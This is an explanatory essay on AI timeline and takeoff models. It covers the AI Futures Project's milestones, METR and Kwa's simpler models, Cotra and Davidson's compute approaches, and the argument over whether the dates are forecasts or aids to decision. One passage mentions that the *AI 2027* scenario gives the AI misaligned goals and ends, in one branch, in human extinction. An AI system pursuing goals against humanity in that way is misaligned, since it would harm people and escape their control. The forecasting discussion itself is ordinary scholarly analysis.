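# AI Timeline and Takeoff Models: Forecasts or Aids to Decision?

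## The question and the terms it uses

An AI timeline model is a set of equations and estimates that gives a date, or a range of dates, by which artificial intelligence will reach a stated ability. A takeoff model estimates how fast AI will improve once it can do the research that improves it. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the speed of computers with that of the human brain and estimated that human-level machines would arrive in 2010. Current models start from other measurements, such as how well AI performs on programming tasks, how much it speeds up engineers, or how much revenue AI companies earn.

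Much of the current argument concerns the work of the AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. The group published its *AI Futures Model* (2025) with a warning that nobody should completely trust it or any other model. Data supported only some of its inputs, and the rest were intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo added that he did not trust the model very much on timelines and trusted it less on takeoff, but knew of no single method he trusted more.

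Eleven months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, ran a filtered version of the same model alongside several simpler extrapolations. They forecast that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. They acknowledged that the modelling might contain errors but thought these very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions, and they called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Their largest single piece of evidence came from METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, which estimated in a report that progress at the AI company Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate. Lifland and his co-authors attributed a 1.7-fold acceleration to AI itself. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive settings of their model had implied less than a 4% chance of an acceleration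 that large by November. Outsiders could not easily check the new figure because Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

A group publishes a model that yields a date, tells people not to trust the model fully, and asks them to act on it. Whether that is reasonable depends on what kind of statement the date is.

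### Timelines, takeoff and milestones

An AI timeline is an estimate, usually a probability distribution, of when AI will reach a stated ability. The estimate can change greatly with how that ability is described. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. The two descriptions sound nearly the same, but the medians are 69 years apart. Some people use "timelines" to refer to events rather than abilities. The blogger thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* lists several, including the first large effects on the physical world and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

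To avoid this muddle the AI Futures Project mostly drops the phrase "artificial general intelligence" and uses narrower milestones:

- **Automated Coder (AC):** AI for which a leading AI company would sooner lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):** AI for which a company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.
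- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- **Artificial superintelligence (ASI):** AI whose lead over the best humans, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is twice the lead of the best humans over the median professional.

The tests for Automated Coder (AC) and SAR are thought experiments about a choice, so a company could have an AC and still employ all its programmers. SAR differs from AC in research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results.

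The definitions have also changed over time, which can mislead anyone comparing old dates with new ones. In the AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast*, which accompanied the group's 2025 work, a SAR had to do the best human researcher's job faster, and cheaply enough to run in many copies. The newer SAR only has to match the best researchers. An older coding milestone, the superhuman coder, was also harder to meet than AC. Some of the difference between 2025 and 2026 dates for the same label therefore comes from the easier definition.

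Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. The word also refers to the speed of that change. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts the time until AC or SAR as timelines and the time from SAR to ASI and beyond as takeoff. The AI Futures Project often starts takeoff earlier, at AC. Takeoff estimates are distributions too. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, gave a 30% chance that AI would get from AC to ASI within a year and a 60% chance that it would within three.

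Four more terms describe what the models measure and extrapolate. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. An AI with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The figure does not measure how long the AI can work or how long it needs to finish the task.

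Uplift is the factor by which AI help speeds up a kind of work, so 2x means twice as fast. It can differ from one kind of work to another. If programmers write code twice as fast but still wait just as long for experiments to finish, coding uplift is 2x, but research as a whole speeds up by less. This is why Lifland and his co-authors considered a 1.7-fold acceleration of overall progress much more significant than employees becoming 1.7 times as productive.

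Effective compute is the computing power used in training, multiplied by gains in software efficiency. A company that doubles its hardware and also finds a method needing half as much computation for the same result has quadrupled its effective compute. In superexponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before, for example six months, then five, then four. In exponential growth, the doubling time stays fixed. The choice between the two can change the date a model produces by many years.

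### Reading a distribution

A probability distribution over dates spreads 100% of belief across the years in which something might happen. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses the example of Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026 for the arrival of AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Kokotajlo estimated about a 10% chance that such an AI would arrive by 2027, a 27% chance by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. His estimate did not reach 90% until some year after 2050.

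The mode is the most likely year, at the peak of the curve, here 2028. The median is the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%, here 2030. The 80% interval runs from the date by which that chance reaches 10% to the date by which it reaches 90%, here from 2027 to beyond 2050. There is a one in five chance that the true date falls outside this interval.

The mode and median differ because the distribution is lopsided. The event cannot happen in the past but might happen very late, so the curve rises steeply to its peak and then declines over decades. As a result, Kokotajlo thought the event would probably *not* have happened by the year he considered most likely. Newspapers have mistakenly compared an old mode with a new median and reported the difference as a change of mind.

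Ord objects that no single number sums up such a curve. He instead divides it by US presidential terms, giving 28% to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that, and 24% to everything later. He argues that a policymaker who heard only "four years" would take it to mean three to five. Ord imagines a sharper policymaker replying that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. He thinks this is a fairly good summary, though it understates how much information the curve contains. That seems right, because a 10% chance within about a year is a lot of information if the event is serious enough.

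The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) has since moved the group's medians for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier. In November the group put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%, compared with between 10 and 27% on Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve.

### Forecast, projection, scenario, decision support

A forecast gives the probability of a future event and can be scored against what happens. For example, a weather service might forecast a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. A dry day would not refute that forecast, but it should rain on about 70% of the days that receive it. Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the events happen.

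A projection is a claim about what would happen if stated assumptions held. For example, a bank might tell a borrower that, at today's interest rate and payments, the mortgage will end in March 2045. If the rate later rises, the calculation is still correct, because the bank did not predict that the rate would stay the same.

A scenario is one concrete, internally consistent course of events, with no claim that it is the most likely. A fire drill script in which a fire starts in the second-floor kitchen and blocks the east stairs is a scenario. Decision support is the use of a model to compare actions, expose assumptions or coordinate people, whether or not the model's dates can be trusted. A couple who build a spreadsheet to compare renting with buying may doubt every number in it and still learn that the choice depends entirely on how long they stay in the city.

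Real publications mix these. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story that ends in superintelligence and, in one of its two endings, human extinction. They described it as one of many possible futures, as one would a scenario, but gave their goal as predictive accuracy, as one would for a forecast. The year in the title was their mode at publication, and their medians were later. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggested that people think of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning faster than about four in five of the ways things might go.

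Lifland explained the mixture on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. The team tried to write what it thought most likely on the large points, such as the timing and whether the AI's goals would match human ones. It then added details that it knew were individually unlikely. For instance, the specific goals it gave the AI had a probability of perhaps 10 or 20%.

He also pointed out that a scenario built by always choosing the most likely next step would include too few drastic events. If a drastic event has a 3% chance of happening in any given month, "nothing drastic" is the best guess every month, yet the chance of at least one such event over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%.

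The distinction between forecast and projection is no clearer. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) announced that their dates would from then on be conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. They conceded that they had not been clear about this before, and that some of them had already been assuming it while their documentation implied otherwise. This condition makes the dates close to projections. It also makes them hard to score, because the group wants governments and companies to slow down, and if they do, the condition fails and the original dates can't be tested.

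### The model's output and its author's forecast

A model's output is what its equations return for a given set of inputs. An all-things-considered forecast is the forecaster's own probability distribution, which corrects that output for what the model leaves out. The two can differ by years. In December 2025, the AI Futures Model with Lifland's inputs gave a median of late 2030 for AC, while Lifland's own median was mid-2032. He chose the later date mainly to allow for mistakes he had not yet found and for possible shortages of training data.

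The correction can go in either direction. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Lifland's January median was about a year and a half later than the model's for AC and about a year and a half earlier for TED-AI. He thought the model's takeoff was too slow because the model left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy.

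The group runs its model many times with inputs drawn at random from ranges, then takes the median of the resulting dates. It can also run the model once with every input set to its own median. The date from this single run can be mistaken for the median of the many runs, but the two sometimes differ significantly. Anyone quoting "the model's prediction" therefore has to say which date they mean and whose inputs were used.

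### Three views and where they part

Some people read the models as forecasts. On this view, the dates are claims about the world, and people should score them, improve them and weight them by their track record.

Others think the models are too weak to rely on. They say that too many of the inputs are guesses and too little of the structure has been tested, so the output should not guide anyone's career or any government's policy, whether the modelers call it a forecast or an aid to decision.

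A third group values the models as aids to decision. People face deep uncertainty here, meaning that they do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities to put into it. An explicit model can still help them compare plans, find where they disagree and coordinate.

The views differ on four questions. One is what a simulation can show when nobody can check it against what it simulates. The worry is structural error, which is error in the model's equations that better parameter values cannot fix. A possible answer is exploratory modelling, which means running a model under many different assumptions to see which plans fail under which assumptions, instead of seeking one best estimate.

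Recent assessments also disagree about how well the models have done so far. In November 2026, Lifland and his co-authors judged AI-driven acceleration to be five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The same month, the writer Ramez Naam used data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI handles far shorter tasks in real work than that scenario implied, and that the gap is growing.

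People also disagree about when a better forecast would change a plan. A robust plan does acceptably across a wide range of futures, though it may be the best in none. If such a plan exists, the exact date matters less. thezvi wants plans that work whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027. *The practical value of flawed models* doubts that robust plans exist in AI governance, or that they would be much good if they did.

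The remaining question is how readers interpret the models, since a carefully hedged distribution may reach a minister or a newspaper as a single year.

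## How the models turn assumptions into dates

To get a date, a modeler needs a measure of how capable AI is now, a threshold that counts as arrival, and a rate of progress between the two. The models differ in what they measure, how they set the threshold, and whether AI's help with research changes the rate.

### From brains to benchmarks

Moravec based his threshold on the processing speed of the human brain, and in 1999 he moved his date from 2010 to 2040. But a fast computer also needs the right software, and training that software can take far more computation than running it. So in 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, meaning one with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution.

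A review by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, describes Cotra's method. She took several reference points from biology, including the computation a brain performs over a lifetime and the computation it took for evolution to produce that brain. The resulting estimates of the computation needed for transformative AI ran from about 10²⁴ to about 10⁵² operations, and she weighted them to get a probability distribution. She also estimated how much computation developers could afford in each year, given cheaper hardware, better algorithms and bigger budgets. If 30% of the distribution lies below what developers can afford in some year, there is a 30% chance that transformative AI is feasible by then. Epoch AI gives her median as 2052, while the AI Futures Project gives it as 2050.

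Tom Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model kept the brain-based requirement but added a feedback loop. Davidson divided AI research into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute it would take to go from automating 20% of them to automating all. As AI takes over tasks, research speeds up, effective compute grows faster, and AI can take over more tasks. Davidson's own settings gave 2040 for artificial general intelligence. According to the AI Futures Project, compute and algorithms have improved faster than he expected, and updated settings give medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

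Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) puts a similar loop inside a model of the whole economy. One module converts investment into effective compute, another converts effective compute into the share of work tasks that AI can do, and a third converts that automation into economic output, part of which is reinvested in AI. The automated share stays at its starting value until effective compute passes a threshold. After that, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates the same additional share of tasks, until AI can do all of them.

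Suppose full automation takes 10³⁶ operations and automation starts to rise at 10³⁰. The gap is six factors of ten, so each tenfold increase automates a sixth of the tasks that remained at the start. With a gap of three factors of ten, each would automate a third. Davidson introduced this "FLOP gap" (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation), and a smaller gap makes automation arrive more abruptly.

*GATE* also handles investment differently from the other models. An imaginary planner divides the economy's output between consumption, computer hardware, research and other capital to maximise people's consumption over time. Its investment figures are therefore closer to an estimate of what would be worth spending than to a forecast of what companies will spend. The AI Futures Project reports that artificial general intelligence arrives in 2034 under *GATE*'s median settings.

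By 2025, the AI Futures Project thought that benchmark results were better evidence about the threshold than comparisons with the brain. METR had found that the time horizon of leading AIs was growing roughly exponentially. Anyone who guessed what time horizon an AC would need could extend this trend to estimate a date. But growth would slow if companies ran short of chips or money, and speed up if AI accelerated research or if longer horizons became easier to gain. The AI Futures Project built its own model to represent these effects.

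### A model with three inputs

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues published a much smaller model that anyone can work by hand, and called it the best simple model for predicting AC. It extrapolates coding uplift by doubling AI's contribution at a steady pace. That contribution is uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1x means that AI gives no speed-up.

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2x, an uplift of 20x at AC, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings (log₂ 19), or about 21 months. That puts AC in May 2028, counting from mid-August 2026.

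The general formula is:

months until AC = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1)]

Changing one input at a time shows how much each of them matters:

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Doublings needed | Months | AC arrives |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2x | 6.57 | 33 | May 2029 |
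| Present uplift of 4x | 2.66 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift of 32x at AC | 4.95 | 25 | September 2028 |

An error in the doubling time lengthens or shortens the whole wait in proportion. Errors in the other inputs matter less because the wait depends on their logarithms. If AC required twice as much gain from AI as Kokotajlo thought, it would arrive only one doubling time, or five months, later.

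Kokotajlo arrived at 2x by weighing widely differing estimates. A METR study had found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4x. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7x for AI research labour as a whole, and the figure for coding alone was presumably higher.

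The doubling time also came from surveys. Anthropic employees' reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which is about 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. But the later survey covered Claude Mythos Preview, a model well ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Treating it as if it had arrived on trend lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then raised his estimate to five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who felt progress was slower.

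Employees may well exaggerate how much AI helps them. But if they always overstate uplift minus 1 by the same factor, the doubling time stays the same. It would be too short only if their exaggeration had grown over time.

### Growth that reaches infinity

In the three-input model every doubling takes equally long, so uplift never becomes infinite. Superexponential growth is different. Suppose the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for all of them, in months, is:

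5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50

If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, ten doublings take about 33 months and twenty take about 44. Infinitely many fit into 50 months, ten times the length of the first, so by then the quantity has passed every finite value. More generally, if each doubling takes a fraction *b* of the time of the one before, all of them together take 1 ÷ (1 − *b*) times as long as the first.

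The AI Futures Project allows time horizons to become infinite because AI may eventually beat humans at coding tasks of every length. Suppose a company should use AI for tasks shorter than the AI's horizon and hire a human for longer ones. If AI is better at every length, there is no length at which the company should switch to a human, so the horizon has no finite value. An exponential trend would never reach this point because it stays finite at every date. The group acknowledges that the change could instead come as a sudden jump, and it is disputed whether a smooth superexponential is the right assumption.

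The choice of growth curve also affects how much the threshold matters. Suppose an AI has a horizon of one working hour and a first doubling time of four months. With exponential growth, it needs 44 months to reach a horizon of one working year (about 2,000 hours) and 50 months to reach three working years. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, it needs about 27 months and 29 months. Tripling the threshold therefore adds six months in the first case and two in the second.

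In the AI Futures Model, horizons grow superexponentially with effective compute, so their path over time also depends on how fast effective compute grows. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's settings with a purely exponential trend gave AC in 2034, five years later than with his preferred superexponential trend. Adding the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent AI models moved the exponential result to 2030. METR found that changing one input, how much easier or harder successive doublings become, could move AC from 2028 to 2049.

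### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model is a loop of equations that a computer works through one time step after another. The modelers supply forecasts of the leading company's computing power and human workforce. The loop then runs as follows:

1. Training compute multiplied by software efficiency gives effective compute.
2. As effective compute rises, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks and has better research taste.
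3. Human and AI coders, together with the computing power available for experiments, determine how many experiments the company completes.
4. Research taste determines how much it gains from each experiment.
5. The resulting research raises software efficiency, and the loop starts again.

The same equations apply throughout, but different parts of the loop matter most at different times. The AI Futures Project therefore divides the process into three stages.

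Stage 1 runs until AC. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. The group set the curve's default ceiling at 105% so that it crosses 100% at a finite level of effective compute. With a ceiling of exactly 100%, humans would always have some coding left to do. Until AI can do every task, the remaining ones limit overall coding progress, because extra work on one task is a poor substitute for work on another.

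Adding coders also has diminishing returns. A hundred times as much coding labour working in parallel has roughly the same effect as making the coders ten times faster. Research as a whole speeds up by less, because it also has to wait for experiments.

The original model set the effective compute needed for AC by extrapolating time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two other methods, and each forecaster gave all three a weight. One method uses the leading AI company's revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The modelers extend that relationship and guess how much revenue a company would have on reaching AC. For the other method, they enter the present coding uplift and its doubling time, which determine how automation rises with effective compute, and then find the level at which AI alone would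 be worth more than human coders alone.

With Kokotajlo's own inputs, his full model gave a median date for AC of about December 2027, some five months earlier than the hand calculation. The full model can give an earlier date because it includes AI speeding up the growth of effective compute and uplift doubling faster as AC approaches.

Stage 2 runs from AC to SAR. By then, coding is automated, so the remaining human advantage is research taste. Lifland's median estimate in August was that the best researchers get about four times as much value from an experiment as the median researcher. The length of this stage depends on how good AI's research taste already is at AC, how quickly it improves, and how much automated coding speeds up research. If a lack of computing power already limits experiments, even unlimited programming labor won't help much.

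Stage 3 starts when AI can do all the research. Better AI researchers then produce better AI researchers, until progress approaches the limits of intelligence. In some runs, AI goes from SAR to ASI in months. In others, this feedback loop fizzles out and AI needs much more computing power to reach ASI. The model is mainly about AI research, but TED-AI and ASI require general ability, so the model has to convert one into the other. The group describes this conversion as very rough.

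A change in August made takeoff somewhat slower. Better algorithms had previously taken effect at once, but in the revised version the company has to train a new model before it benefits from them.

### When takeoff accelerates

A simpler equation shows why Stage 3 can go either way. Let *S* be software efficiency and *L* the amount of research labour:

*S*′/*S* = *a* · *L*^λ · *S*^(−β)

The left-hand side is the growth rate of software efficiency, and *a* is a constant. The exponent λ describes diminishing returns to labour. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers only double the rate of progress. The exponent β describes how much harder improvements become as software gets better and researchers use up the easy ideas.

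While humans do the research, *L* doesn't depend on *S*. Better software makes further progress harder, so the growth rate falls unless the company keeps hiring. After full automation, better software also provides more labour, because the same chips can run more AI researchers. Suppose that *L* becomes proportional to *S*, so that *L* = *kS*. Then:

*S*′/*S* = *a* · *k*^λ · *S*^(λ − β)

Progress accelerates if the ratio *r* = λ/β exceeds 1, because each improvement then raises the growth rate. If *r* equals 1, growth is exponential. If *r* is less than 1, software still improves, but more and more slowly.

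The equation also gives the rate at which research accelerates. Labour multiplies the rate of research by *L*^λ, and this multiplier is now proportional to *S*^λ. The multiplier doubles when *S* grows by a factor of 2^(1/λ), which changes the growth rate of *S* by a factor of 2^(1 − 1/*r*). Each doubling of the multiplier therefore takes *b* = 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

The takeoff model behind *AI 2027* uses values of *r* of 2.77 and 1.56 in different places, so the ratio of each doubling time to the one before, *b*, is 0.64 or 0.78. If the first doubling takes six months and *b* is 0.7, the infinite series of doublings adds up to 20 months. However large *r* is, *b* can't fall below 0.5, so all the doublings together take at least twice as long as the first. Real systems would reach physical limits before completing infinitely many doublings.

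This calculation leaves out the growth of computing power. The AI Futures Model includes it and focuses on research taste instead of the number of researchers. The AI Futures Project calls it a "taste-only singularity" when improvements in taste, without extra computing power or coding help, would make each doubling faster than the last. This requires taste to improve faster with effective compute than new ideas become harder to find, which is the same form of condition as before.

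Lifland's median inputs did not meet this condition. The two rates were 0.248 and 0.315, which gives an *r* of about 0.79 and makes each doubling take 20% longer than the one before. But his inputs were uncertain enough that doublings got faster in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they sped up at least as sharply as in the *AI 2027* model. Takeoff could still be fast without a taste-only singularity, because computing power keeps growing and automated coding helps a little. With Lifland's inputs, 43% of simulations went from AC to ASI in under three years.

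### From one run to a distribution

In a Monte Carlo simulation, modelers run a model many times with randomly drawn inputs. The model's probability that a milestone arrives by a given date is the share of runs in which it does. If AC arrives before 2030 in 600 of 1,000 runs, the model's probability of AC before 2030 is 60%.

Suppose that in the three-input model the doubling time is equally likely to be 3.5 or 5 months, present uplift is equally likely to be 1.2x or 2x, and neither depends on the other. The four combinations give November 2027, May 2028, July 2028 and May 2029, each with a 25% chance, so the chance of AC by the end of May 2028 is 50%. All of this spread comes from the ranges that somebody chose for the inputs.

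Modelers also have to decide whether the inputs vary together. The AI Futures Project assumed that if AI improves quickly at coding, it probably also improves quickly at research taste. Runs with an early AC therefore tend to have a fast takeoff. Kokotajlo was unsure about this and suggested that a late AC might lead to an extremely fast takeoff, because companies would have accumulated so much computing power by then.

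Forecasters can also correct individual runs of a model. In August, Brendan Halstead, another of the group's forecasters, allowed for the automation of hardware research by giving each run a maximum takeoff length, chosen at random from two years, five years, ten years or no limit. In a quarter of runs he also imposed a minimum of six months, in case research involves delays that the equations leave out.

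New evidence can also rule out some runs. When Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts in November, they kept the model's existing input ranges but used only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. The median date for SAR in those runs was February 2027. They then also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May. This moved the dates later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 over six months was slower than was typical in the first set of runs. The model had given such a large speed-up a low probability, so the filtered dates come from a small and unusual part of the original distribution.

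The group's simpler November models did not depend on that small set of runs. One extended the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line and gave SAR in July or September 2027, depending on whether it allowed for uncertainty in the inputs. Another extended Anthropic's figures on how much of its research work AI had automated and gave late 2027. A third extrapolated employees' self-reported uplift exponentially and gave mid-2028. None of the three allowed for AI speeding up progress further.

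### Eight inputs instead of 33

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR wrote a research note presenting a model with eight, which took him about 15 hours. He argued that a complex model can be more accurate but can also fit its data too closely, be too sensitive to particular assumptions and be harder to understand. He particularly disliked how much the AI Futures Model depended on time horizons, which he considered too poorly defined to settle whether growth is superexponential.

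Kwa left time horizons out. He also merged coding and research taste into one kind of work, so his model covers timelines but not takeoff. If *f* is the share of AI research that AI can do, *C* is computing power and *S* is software efficiency, the main equation is:

*S*′ = (*L*/(1 − *f*))^α · *C*^ζ · *S*^(1 − β)

Dividing both sides by *S* gives the takeoff equation from above with two changes. Computing power now contributes to research, and human labour counts for more as AI takes over tasks. If AI does half the work, humans can concentrate on the other half and finish it twice as fast. At 99% automation, they finish the remaining 1% a hundred times as fast. The tasks that humans still do always limit the speed of research, because Kwa assumed that AI finishes its own share much faster and that no task can substitute for another.

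The share *f* follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% without reaching it. Kwa's inputs imply that effective compute has to grow between 4.5-fold and 67-fold to take AI from half of research tasks to 73% of them, and between about a thousandfold and 240-millionfold to take it from half to 99%. Most of the uncertainty in the date comes from this input and from β.

Kwa's deliberately conservative assumptions exclude full automation and superexponential growth in time horizons. His ranges also exclude a takeoff driven by software alone. When *f* is close to 1, the contribution of research labour to software growth rises with *S* to the power of at most about 0.23, while the increasing difficulty of research lowers growth by a factor of *S* to the power of at least 0.3. Software improvements therefore slow further software growth in every run, and any sustained acceleration has to come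 from more computing power or more people.

Even so, Kwa's model reached 99% automation of AI research in the early 2030s. He gave the median as late 2032 in one place and mid-2032 in another. By 2035, most simulations produced 300 to 3,000 times as much research output. He put little weight on the exact date because he hadn't thought much about the input values. He was more confident that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalled or people deliberately slowed it down. In his own model, a median after 2036 required both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns.

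This agreement is some evidence that the AI Futures Model's dates don't depend on its extra detail. It is weaker evidence that the dates are right, because Kwa based his model on that one and took many of his input values from earlier models and from asking around.

### Measured inputs and guesses

The table shows where some of the most important inputs come from.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
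| Computation needed to train transformative AI (Cotra) | 10²⁴ to 10⁵² operations | Guessed from biological comparisons |
| Doubling time of time horizons (AI Futures Model, April 2026) | 4 to 4.5 months | Measured trend, adjusted by judgement |
| Time horizon needed for AC, at 80% success (AI Futures Model, April 2026) | 1 year for Kokotajlo | Guessed |
| Revenue growth per 15 index points (AI Futures Model) | Tenfold | Measured |
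| Revenue at AC (AI Futures Model) | Varies by forecaster | Guessed |
| Present coding uplift (three-input model) | 2x | Guessed from conflicting measurements |
| Doubling time of uplift minus 1 (three-input model) | 5 months | Guessed from staff surveys |
| Coding uplift at AC (three-input model) | 20x | Guessed, starting from the full model's 32x |
| Research value of top against median researchers (AI Futures Model) | About 4x | Guessed, partly from an unpublished evaluation |
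| Share of AI research automated in January 2026 (METR) | 25 to 50% | Guessed |
| Growth in computing power (METR) | 2.6x a year until 2029, then slower | Near term matches Epoch AI's estimates; later years guessed |
| Difficulty exponent β (METR) | 0.3 to 1 | Guessed |

The thresholds are especially hard to measure because nobody has seen an AC. In April, the AI Futures Project explained that Kokotajlo had cut his required time horizon from three years to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. He was responding to evidence, but he didn't use a formula to get from that evidence to the new number.

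Even the best recent measurement needed a good deal of judgement before modellers could use it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal company data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This figure was measured, although the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement. METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration was much less certain.

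In informal polls, Anthropic employees reported that the company's latest model made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered this very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and answered only about their own work. If the coding uplift were 12x in October 2026, the three-input model would require less than one more doubling and would give AC in February 2027. With the lowest figure from METR's earlier study, 1.04x in August, it would give spring 2030.

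## The case for reading the models as forecasts

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues treat the dates they publish as claims about the world, held with a stated confidence. They want people to check these dates and improve on the bad ones. They invited readers to argue with *AI 2027* and planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

### Planning already assumes probabilities

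People who decline to forecast AI still have to make decisions that depend on what they think is likely. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion on safeguards that would prevent $20 billion of damage if an AC arrives before 2030, and would be useless otherwise. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of an AC by then is above 5%. A minister who refuses because nobody can predict AI is acting as if the chance were lower than that. Other people could challenge the minister's estimate if it were stated.

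The pseudonymous blogger titotal, a critic of the group's models, advised people to look for plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty. Lifland, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as elifland, largely agreed about timing. He didn't want people to do things that would backfire if AI took a long time. But he thought the advice was hard to follow without at least a vague idea of how likely each possibility was. No plan works in every conceivable future, so a planner has to leave some out, presumably the least likely ones. Lifland also wanted to know how much probability titotal put on artificial general intelligence by 2030. Two people who both prepare for a long wait may still act very differently if one puts that chance at 2% and the other at 40%.

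This argument supports giving explicit probabilities, but not necessarily detailed ones. The minister only needs to know whether the chance is above or below 5%, and Lifland asked only for a vague distribution.

Some people object to giving any probability to events like the automation of coding by AI, which will happen only once, because probability usually describes well-behaved processes that repeat, such as coin flips. In the Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, defends probabilities for events that don't repeat and are hard to model, such as Joe Biden winning the 2024 election and people landing on Mars before 2050. Each election happens only once too, but there have been many elections, so people can find out whose probabilities tend to be good. Forecasters of AI milestones have far fewer comparable events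 to learn from.

### What a model adds to intuition

A model can combine more considerations than forecasters could in their heads. Few people could work out unaided what happens to the predicted date if hiring slows, computing power keeps growing for four years and AI gradually takes over coding. With a model, forecasters can judge each of these separately and let the computer combine them. The AI Futures Project thinks that intuition is still unavoidable because, for example, somebody has to judge whether current AI lacks something essential, and no formula settles that. But a model lets readers see where the date came from and replace any guess they disagree with.

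The group's own mistakes show why this is useful. With Lifland's median inputs, the model behind *AI 2027* gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder, while the December 2025 model gave December 2031. The group could break this five-year difference down:

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---:|
| AI speeds up research less before full coding automation | 2 years |
| Revised inputs, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |
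| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year |

Part of the two-year delay came from fixing a programming bug, and part came from correcting an assumption the group hadn't realised it was making, that improvements in software don't get harder to find. Someone with a strong feeling that coding automation would come in 2027 might have relied on the same assumption for years without anybody noticing.

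These changes to the model moved the group's views more than all the new evidence it had seen since *AI 2027*. The group takes this as a sign that modelling is worthwhile. It is also a reason for caution, because if improving the model can push a forecast date five years later, the next improvement might shift it by several more years in either direction.

A model also helps people decide which disagreements to spend time on. Lifland told AXRP that the most important input for takeoff was how quickly AI's research taste improves as AI becomes more capable, and that there was essentially no public research on it. Lifland and colleagues report that an evaluation by P-Zero Research later led him to raise his estimate of this rate by about a tenth. He would like critics to pick the input they think is most wrong and explain why, but few have done so. Kokotajlo, though, thought in December 2025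 that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about the value of any one number.

The AI Futures Project's best guess is that quantitative extrapolation has a better track record than intuition alone. It cites early forecasters who extrapolated computing power. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029, and since 2001 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given it a 50% chance by 2028. Those dates seem far more reasonable now than they did to most people then.

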